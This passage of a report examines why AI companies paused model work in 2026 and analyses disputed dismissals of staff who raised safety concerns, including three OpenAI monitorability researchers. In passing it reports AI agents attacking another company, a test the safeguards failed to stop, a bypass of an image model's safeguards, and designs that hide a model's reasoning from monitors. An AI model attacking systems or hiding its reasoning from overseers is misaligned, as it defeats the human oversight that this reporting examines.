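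Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay could grow. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

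A delay at this stage is easier to accept than one just before a launch. Customers don't yet expect the model on a particular day, and the company hasn't spent most of the money. The delay also gives the safety team time to work before the training team can use up that time. Investors showed no sign of alarm. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, although they were recovering from a fall the week before.

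Much less is public about Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. His remark is evidence that Meta accepted a delay, but outsiders can't tell from it how serious the concerns were or whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

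### What moved the dates?

By the employees' account, OpenAI staff complained about monitoring for months and got little response. The company started pausing work within weeks of discovering the breach, which suggests that it acted because of the breach and not because of the internal warnings. The breach may also explain why researchers succeeded in stopping GPT-6.1 Astra. By late September, executives had seen agents attack another company and could no longer treat a worrying test result as a remote possibility.

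Outside pressure was also growing. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. By 10 August, more than 1,100 employees of technology companies had signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on managing the pace of AI development, according to Reuters. That day, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about its monitoring. The company announced its first pause eight days later. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, apparently the same letter. That is a lot of internal pressure, even though the signatories were asking the government to act, not their managers.

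These events came too close together for an outsider to say how much each one mattered, but their dates rule out some explanations. California sued in November, after all of OpenAI's announced pauses, and the Times published the employees' warnings the day after OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have known about the article beforehand, because reporters usually ask a company for comment, but there is no evidence that this affected the decision.

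Anthropic's November delay is the one most likely to have happened without an incident forcing it. Its setting was also political, since Democrats had just won the midterm elections and Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous projects. Hours later, Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's September pause in their own essay and argued that common standards should keep cautious companies from falling behind. A company that wants its rivals to slow down gains credibility by slowing down first, so both companies could gain as well as lose from announcing their delays, though that does not make the delays insincere.

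### Stopping by default

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to the most severe alerts. The people on call must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The new rule requires those who want to continue to show that the alert is false, which matters most when a deadline makes everyone want to keep going. The company also plans to specify who can stop work and who can approve a restart. It has told House Democrats that engineers are building automatic shutdowns, according to The Next Web (2026).

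This procedure begins when an alert fires or someone notices that a model has misbehaved. The two employees instead reported that nobody was monitoring the models properly. OpenAI has addressed that gap by requiring monitors on all tests and reinforcement learning in which its most capable models use tools. An employee who finds a different weakness would still have to persuade an executive who wants to keep a launch on schedule.

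A company could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing a minimum testing period that starts when training ends. In the 70-day example, the testers would keep their 21 days and the launch would move to day 84. The engineer's colleagues could read the logs without causing further delay, and everyone could see that training had caused the 14-day delay.

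## What do disputed dismissals at AI companies show?

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring have stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they faced consequences for speaking up. Other dissenters are known by name because they lost their jobs and said their warnings were the reason. Their employers usually gave a different reason, or none.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

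Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the ethics of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google asked her to withdraw it, according to Fortune (2020). She told her managers she would leave unless they met certain conditions. She also emailed a group of women colleagues and their allies, telling them to stop writing documents because it made no difference. Platformer published the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

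Google cut off Gebru's access in early December, before she returned from holiday. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had offered to leave if Google refused her demands and that the company accepted her resignation, VentureBeat reported. Gebru said Google had fired her. She said she had asked to negotiate a last date once she was back, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. She also posted part of the message that ended her job. In it, Google said that aspects of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager, according to NDTV.

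The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving later, and Google ended her job at once. The email setting out her conditions would show how firm her offer to leave was, but outsiders seem to know it only from each side's description.

Google's motive is harder to establish. Dean said the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication and left out too much relevant research. Gebru said Google was silencing her. Managers could have been reacting to the paper, to her conditions or to her email. Of these, only the paper was clearly about risks to people outside the company.

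Mitchell defended Gebru and criticised Google on Twitter. She and Gebru had also raised concerns that Google was starting to censor papers critical of its products, according to Capacity Media. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account for downloading and sharing emails about Gebru's departure, Business Insider reported in *Google fires top AI ethicist 2 months after co-leader's ousting*. She had used a script to search thousands of files for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru, according to Android Central's *Google fires another AI Ethics lead while promising to do better*.

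Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It told Axios (2021) that a review had found she took confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to speak up about inequality and Gebru's dismissal. Google has not published a list of the files, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive they were.

Neither woman seems to have taken Google to court. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised, and AIWI lists changes to the company's internal policies among the results of her case. Samy Bengio, a senior AI scientist at Google, left after the two dismissals. Gebru's paper still came out at an academic conference in March 2021.

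### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. He said he shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and, after a serious security incident a few weeks later, with a couple of board members. According to him, OpenAI's HR department then gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board.

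He said OpenAI told him the main reason for his dismissal was a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a document of his own ideas about safety and security for comment. He said OpenAI staff commonly did this at the time and that he had removed sensitive details first. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, and also accused him of being less than forthcoming with its investigators.

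Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

Nobody disputes that he sent a document to outsiders. If he has accurately described the explanation he was given, it is unusually direct evidence of motive, because employers rarely tell someone that a warning contributed to their dismissal. But the public has only his recollection and a short denial. OpenAI has published neither the memo nor the document, and no notes of the meeting have become public.

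He does not appear to have sued. He published a widely read series of essays on the future of AI and founded an investment firm. His case also bears on whether bad news can reach directors without going through management. Employees who believe a colleague got a formal warning for writing to the board will probably be less willing to write to it themselves.

### Devin Kim at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok. Kim joined in 2024 as one of its early engineers and came to lead work on research tools for post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a trained model behaves. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026. The account below comes from press reports of his complaint, which gives only his side and was written to win the case.

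Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety and that Grok could encourage discrimination or help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected these concerns even though Musk had asked for proper safety testing. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim alleges that Ba said AI would "kill us all anyway" and preferred releasing an unsafe model to a poorly performing one. He also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures about a coding model to avoid an audit required by European rules, and that Musk had to step in.

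After Grok compared itself to Hitler in July 2025, xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim worked on re-evaluating Grok's biases after the episode. Kim says he was about to present his safety findings to the company's leadership in mid-September when Ba called him into an office and told him they should go their separate ways.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. xAI has since become SpaceX SI, as Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit* notes. By the end of November the case appeared to be unresolved, with no public ruling or settlement and no public explanation from the company for the dismissal.

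Other sources support some of the background. In lawsuits filed on 23 November, Virginia and Oregon allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. AIWI gives a similar figure for xAI's whole safety organisation during most of 2025. These claims may share a source, and a company that neglects safety can still dismiss an engineer for an unrelated reason.

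The law also affects how Kim reportedly words his claim that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" it would commit unlawful acts. SB 53's protection for reports of grave dangers had not yet taken effect when he lost his job, so his lawyers have a reason to connect each safety concern to a law that xAI might break. The alleged attempt to avoid a European audit may help him more than his broader warnings because it concerns a specific legal duty.

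Kim alleges that Musk supported safety testing, which could help either side. xAI might argue that it had no reason to punish Kim for requesting tests its owner wanted. Kim could reply that Ba had a personal reason to stop him from telling the leadership that its instructions had been ignored. Ba left in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, and Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned public offering, when bad publicity could have hurt the company most, but the timing doesn't show that his allegations are false.

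### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, kept his job. In late 2023 he was testing image generators in his own time when he found what he considered a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He later produced violent and sexualised images with Microsoft's product. He reported the problem to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI.

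He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the post down, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's board. He asked Microsoft to remove the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

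OpenAI said it had investigated his first report and found that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated his work in testing its technology. Within days of his March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had used but left the tool online. AIWI still listed him as a Microsoft employee in March 2026.

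Jones's position differed from the others' in several ways. Anyone could use the product, so he could demonstrate the problem without revealing a secret, and Microsoft never publicly accused him of taking files. He was criticising another team's work. Once he had written to a regulator, dismissing him would have drawn attention and perhaps a lawsuit. One case isn't enough to tell which of these protected him, or whether he just had more tolerant managers. Keeping his job also doesn't rule out quieter retaliation, although he has not publicly alleged any beyond the pressure to delete his post.

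### Why motive is hard to settle

Dissenters often break a rule while pursuing their concern. Someone who thinks her employer is hiding a danger has a reason to save evidence and consult people outside the company. Mitchell gathered emails because she believed Google had mistreated a colleague. A company can enforce a genuine security rule against a dissenter and also welcome her departure.

An employee gathering evidence of retaliation cannot legally take just any document. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, a US appeals court listed factors for judges to weigh, including how the employee got the documents, what was in them, whom she gave them to, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company rules. The engineer who copied test logs to her laptop would have a stronger case under these factors if she had shown the logs only to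 her lawyer, and a weaker one if she could have asked the company to preserve them.

The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of its cause. Kim says he complained repeatedly, so almost any dismissal date would have closely followed a complaint. The planned presentation is more suggestive if Ba knew about it and wanted to prevent it. But a manager who had decided weeks earlier to dismiss someone would also avoid letting him address the leadership first. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that an employer does not show retaliation merely by going ahead, after an employee complains, with a plan it was already considering. A message about Kim's dismissal could therefore be important evidence, depending on whether it was written before or after he scheduled the talk.

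Employers seldom discuss personnel matters, for reasons that apply whether or not they retaliated. They owe former staff some privacy, and a public accusation could bring a defamation claim. Lawyers also advise companies to say little before a trial. Google's detailed accusation against Mitchell was unusual, and it put her at a disadvantage because she could not rebut a claim about files without describing their contents. In the United States, most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. Ba's alleged remark about separate ways would be lawful unless it had an unlawful motive.

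### How courts look for a pretext

Employers rarely admit to an unlawful motive, so judges and juries look for signs of one. One obvious sign is that the company treated other people differently for the same conduct. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an aircraft manufacturer refused to rehire a Black mechanic who had helped block the roads to its plant in a civil rights protest. The Supreme Court accepted his illegal conduct as a lawful reason to refuse him, but said he must have a chance to show that this reason was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious.

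Some of Gebru's colleagues made this kind of comparison in a public post in December 2020. Dean had said that Google required two weeks to review a paper and that Gebru had not allowed enough time. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers on much shorter notice. If they were right, the deadline alone doesn't explain why Google treated her paper as it did, although managers could still have had real objections to its content. For Aschenbrenner, the useful comparison would be with other OpenAI staff who sent safety ideas to outside researchers, and for Mitchell, with other Google employees who moved private data.

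Courts also ask whether a company followed its normal procedure. If it usually interviews an employee and gives a written warning, it needs to explain why it skipped both steps. This comparison is less useful at a young company like xAI, which may have had no settled procedure. An urgent security risk can also justify locking someone out before investigating, as Google did with Mitchell.

In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a company's different justifications at different times were evidence of pretext. Two explanations given together are less suspicious if they are consistent. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that her email to colleagues was unbecoming of a manager. The email could explain why Google did not wait for the departure date she wanted to negotiate. If Gebru had sued and Google had only then cited the email, a court would have had more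 reason to doubt the explanation.

A mistaken reason for a dismissal isn't necessarily a pretext. California's Supreme Court said in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) that an employer's reasons need not be wise or correct if they are not discriminatory. If OpenAI's managers honestly but wrongly believed that Aschenbrenner had leaked a secret, their mistake would not by itself prove retaliation.

California whistleblowers don't have to prove that their employer's stated reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said his employer had dismissed him for reporting a scheme to mistint slow-selling paint, while the company blamed his poor sales. The state's Supreme Court held that he only had to show that his report had contributed to the dismissal. Kim could therefore win without disproving every fault xAI might find with his work, unless xAI met its own heavier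 burden of proof. Kim would still rely on the usual signs to show what Ba was thinking, and on internal messages that xAI may have to hand over in discovery.

Outsiders sometimes judge a disputed dismissal partly by the company's past. Fortune (2020) reported that the US labor board accused Google in December 2020 of using dismissals and intimidation to "quell workplace activism". The Future of Life Institute says Google has often framed high-profile dismissals as security or academic disputes. A pattern of disputed dismissals is a reason to examine the next one closely, but a large company will also dismiss some people who did break security rules.

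### AIWI's cases and the rate of retaliation

AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and large technology companies and has published 22 of them, 16 anonymously. The named whistleblowers are Gebru, Jones, Kokotajlo, Jack Poulson (who objected to a Google search project for China), Frances Haugen of Facebook, and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their own cases but did not contact the companies, so the collection is more reliable on what people alleged than on why their employers acted.

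AIWI found that most of the named whistleblowers first complained inside their company and that most cases later went to regulators or other outside bodies. It also found that every case affected the company, and that two influenced new laws. Jones stayed at Microsoft, and many of the others founded non-profits or kept working in the field.

The finding about company impact is weaker than it sounds, because AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an impact, and almost any case famous enough to include will have increased scrutiny. The collection also can't show how often internal reporting works, because when a manager fixes a problem after one conversation, the employee has no reason to go to a regulator and nobody writes a case study about it.

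Outsiders can't work out the rate of retaliation from public cases either. Suppose 1,000 employees raise safety concerns and companies retaliate against 20 of them. Ten of those 20 go public, along with 10 of the 980 who faced no retaliation. Outsiders see 20 cases, half of them involving retaliation, but the true rate is 2%. Now suppose companies retaliate against 200 of the 1,000, but most of those employees sign confidential settlements and only 10 go public, along with 10 of the other 800. Outsiders again see 20 cases, half of them involving retaliation, but the true rate is 20%.

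Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but reporters follow both closely. The Future of Life Institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Staff there may have had nothing to report, or they may have lacked a safe way to speak up.

A company could come much closer to the true rate with its own records. It would compare employees who had raised a concern with those who had not but who had similar jobs and performance reviews. It would then count how many in each group had left, lost duties or missed a promotion a year later. The reviews would have to predate the concern, because a manager who wanted to punish an employee could start by giving her a poor review.

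## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say it punished them for pressing it on safety and for working with outsiders. The public can follow the case almost week by week, but neither side has released the documents that would show why OpenAI dismissed them.

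### What the researchers wanted

Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitorability, or how well humans can follow a model's written reasoning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, they led a paper arguing that developers should preserve it, and Wang was one of their co-authors. At OpenAI all three worked on safety, Wang as a programme manager.

By the summer of 2026, the researchers feared that new designs would leave humans with less reasoning to read. A language model passes information through a stack of layers and then writes one small piece of text, called a token. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it does more work before writing each token. A model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers and cost less to run. Such a model can also solve more problems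 without writing anything down. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability with Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researchers worried more about later models, which could repeat their layers many more times.

The Wall Street Journal described what happened next in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised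 him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy, by his account.

The researchers also wanted outsiders to have more access. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property from outside view, while Korbak argued internally that METR might get too little access. OpenAI then made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

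### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too warned against an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

In September, investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to read his Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had switched on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes a conversation after a chosen time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. In a post reproduced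 in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. The three researchers also deny being the source, and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse any of the four of leaking to The Information, so the company might believe that Greenblatt received secrets but not that he passed them on.

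### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

A week later the three published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It was addressed to OpenAI's board members, the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve monitorability and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for written rules for such contact, so that employees would not have to guess what the company allowed. Engadget's *Fired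 OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. They agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to monitorability, and said they were completing contracts with outside assessors. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but would not give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

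OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not said publicly what the violations were, when they happened or which rules the three allegedly broke.

### What OpenAI told each of them

The table sets out the reasons the researchers say they heard, their answers, and OpenAI's public comments on those particular points.

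| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unapproved channels and with disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations and, by implication, leaked intellectual property; he used disappearing messages | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and shared no secrets | The same as for Korbak |
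| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

On 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had said or done. Later that month, he told the Journal that the company had objected to unsanctioned channels, and he and Balesni both said that OpenAI leaders had cited disappearing messages. His earlier statement may have meant that nobody had pointed to a particular message.

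OpenAI's comment on Wang leaves more unexplained. If the company did not object to her access, it must have objected to how she used it or to something else. Wang says she shared nothing from the email. Her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive could support her account, but she may no longer have copies, and publishing them could breach her contract.

Other evidence is missing on both sides. Nobody has published OpenAI's permission for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt or the version of the proposal that he sent. The deleted Signal messages may be unrecoverable, in which case neither OpenAI nor the researchers could prove whether the messages contained secrets.

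### A justified security dismissal

If OpenAI dismissed the three for serious security violations, its files should show what information each of them mishandled and which rule that broke. Managers should also have dismissed other employees who did the same thing.

OpenAI has good reason to guard the design of its models. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI was also trying to correct years of weak security. Anyone with access to its code could once see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In August, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. On 13 October, the US Justice Department said federal agents had arrested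 an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Nobody has linked the three researchers to that case, but it shows that OpenAI's fear of insiders was realistic.

OpenAI's public account has also been fairly consistent. Zvi, a blogger who follows the AI industry, quotes early coverage in which OpenAI already said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The "breach of trust" accusation of 9 October was therefore not something wholly new that the company invented after the letter embarrassed it.

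Wang's case is the hardest to explain this way. OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and opening the wrong email in a combined inbox sounds like one. Either her account leaves out something important or OpenAI was not very forgiving in her case.

The most useful evidence would be the investigators' final report and the material they think the researchers disclosed. OpenAI would have a serious reason to dismiss Balesni if, for example, he sent Greenblatt an unpublished detail of Astra's design. It would have a weaker reason if the report established only that he used an unapproved app.

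### Retaliation

If the dismissals were retaliation, managers wanted the three researchers gone because of their views and used the leak inquiry as an excuse. They might have complained about the researchers before 1 September, or forgiven less outspoken employees for similar conduct.

All three had been unusually outspoken. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that Balesni posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had helped make "pacing" a common word for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Acting on their concern about monitorability would also have a commercial cost, because the designs they wanted companies to avoid seem to make models more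 capable and cheaper to run.

Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for raising this concern. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the reasons OpenAI gave were "probably pretextual" because they were weak and differed between simultaneous meetings. The differences are weak evidence, though, because three people can break different rules. A company that dismisses several people after one investigation may also hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others or delete files.

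Some facts count against retaliation. OpenAI chose Korbak to work with METR after he argued for giving the organization more access. Hundreds of other employees signed the petition on pacing AI development, and there is no public sign that the company dismissed them for it. These facts make it unlikely that OpenAI punished everyone who disagreed, but they don't rule out that particular managers had lost patience with three of the most persistent critics.

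OpenAI's agreement with the letter is less informative because, as Zvi points out, the company would have expressed support for those recommendations whether or not it agreed with them. Its denial is also narrower than it first appears. If managers dismissed Korbak because they thought he was too open with METR, OpenAI could truthfully say that he had not lost his job for raising concerns, even though he had lost it for helping outsiders examine a safety failure.

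Messages between the people who decided on the dismissals would be the best evidence of retaliation, especially messages sent before The Information published its article. If, for example, a manager had written in August that Balesni's proposal was becoming a nuisance and that Balesni should be fired, the later discovery of Signal chats would look like an excuse.

### A badly run leak inquiry

The investigators may also have reached a bad decision without wanting to punish dissent. They were looking for the source of a damaging article, and Balesni says they already suspected Greenblatt. People who work on monitorability were likely to know him, so an inquiry into his contacts would lead to safety researchers even if none of them had leaked anything.

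Disappearing messages would then look more suspicious than they were. Korbak says that the setting is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose investigators start with a 5% suspicion that a particular employee is the leaker. Suppose also that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages, but so would 50% of innocent employees who talk to outside researchers. The probability that the employee leaked, once investigators find the setting on, is

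(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

The discovery raises their suspicion from 5% to about 9%, which justifies asking more questions but is a poor reason to dismiss anyone as a leaker. If only 5% of innocent employees used the setting, the same discovery would raise it to nearly 50%, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how common the practice was at OpenAI. The company could still object to employees using an unapproved app for work conversations, regardless of who leaked to The Information.

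An inquiry of this kind could also explain why OpenAI told the researchers so little. Investigators who suspect a leak but cannot prove it may fall back on smaller violations they can prove, such as using Signal or opening an executive's email. Zvi suggests that OpenAI may also have decided to give less detail this time because of Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. Aschenbrenner could describe exactly what the company had told him, which made it look worse.

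The inquiry's full file could test this explanation. It would show whom the investigators questioned, how many of those people had used Signal with outsiders, and what happened to them. The written rules on outside contact that applied in August would also help. The three said in their letter that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and OpenAI may have tightened those norms during the summer without telling staff clearly.

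The published facts suggest that the dismissals more likely resulted from a leak inquiry that found some rule-breaking than from a plan to silence three critics. The inquiry followed a real leak, and investigators questioned other people too. Retaliation could still have played a part, because the people who read the findings had to decide whether to warn the three or dismiss them, and dislike of their criticism could have influenced that decision.

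### How California's whistleblower law might apply

California's SB 53 protects staff who warn about grave dangers only if they work on the risk of safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify because they investigated one of the worst incidents so far. Whether Wang qualifies depends on her duties as a programme manager.

They would also have to show that they reported the right kind of danger to the right person. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, at least one of whom probably had authority over him. Showing that the danger qualifies would be harder. A general worry that future models will be harder to monitor may not be the kind of "specific and substantial" danger the law covers, even if the researcher thinks AI could kill everyone. A report that OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety framework would have a stronger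 claim to protection, but none of the three has publicly described making such a report.

The researchers' contacts with METR and Greenblatt are not protected reports under this law, because neither is a government authority or an OpenAI employee. If OpenAI can prove that it would have dismissed Korbak for those contacts alone, his claim will fail despite his earlier warnings inside the company.

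Some of the other elements are easier to prove. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and the company can hardly deny knowing about their concerns, since it says it "championed their voices". The researchers would also have to connect a protected report to the decision, and the public evidence for this is thin. If they did, OpenAI would face the law's heavier burden of proof. It could not meet that burden by repeating that a breach of trust had occurred, because a court would want to know what the breach was.

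### Fear among colleagues

The researchers say the dismissals have frightened the people they used to work with. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. According to KJZZ, Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Two other former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, publicly criticised OpenAI, and Mishkin warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

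All of this comes from former employees. Zvi noticed in October that current employees were not commenting on the case. They may have been afraid, following instructions, or unaware of what had happened. OpenAI could measure the dismissals' effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised in the months before and after, though a fall might not be visible for some time.

OpenAI's assurance that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns can do little to reassure employees. Understanding AI observes that a company that had retaliated would say the same. Clear rules on outside contact would be more reassuring because employees could check their own conduct against them, but no such rules appear to be public.

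OpenAI has kept working with METR, although the researchers worried that it would use the dismissals as a reason to stop. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. But Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the access Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to treat evaluators much like employees.

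### Congress and the courts

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

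The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for sharing information with an outside safety group. Their account goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI says there were other violations and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

By the end of November, no answer from OpenAI appeared to be public. The company did reply to Casar's August letter about the Hugging Face breach, but he called that reply insufficient because it did not include the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The October letter has no legal force, and its signers belong to the minority party. Democrats will control the House from January, and their committee chairs could then subpoena the investigation report.

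There was also no public sign by then of a lawsuit by the researchers, a settlement or an independent review of the dismissals. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation of the Hugging Face breach but does not mention the three researchers. The attorney general had opened that investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state was therefore investigating the breach at about the time OpenAI dismissed two of the people who had investigated it for the company. None of the three has publicly said they spoke to the attorney general's office. If one did and OpenAI knew, the whistleblower claim would be much stronger.

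## What do resignations and open letters change?

Unlike the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, other critics have chosen to resign, or have kept their jobs and signed an open letter. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

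One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Its managers hardly felt the lost income because the state covered it. Leaving, or "exit," influences managers when they suffer from the loss. A believable threat to leave also makes complaints, or "voice," more effective because it gives managers a reason to listen.

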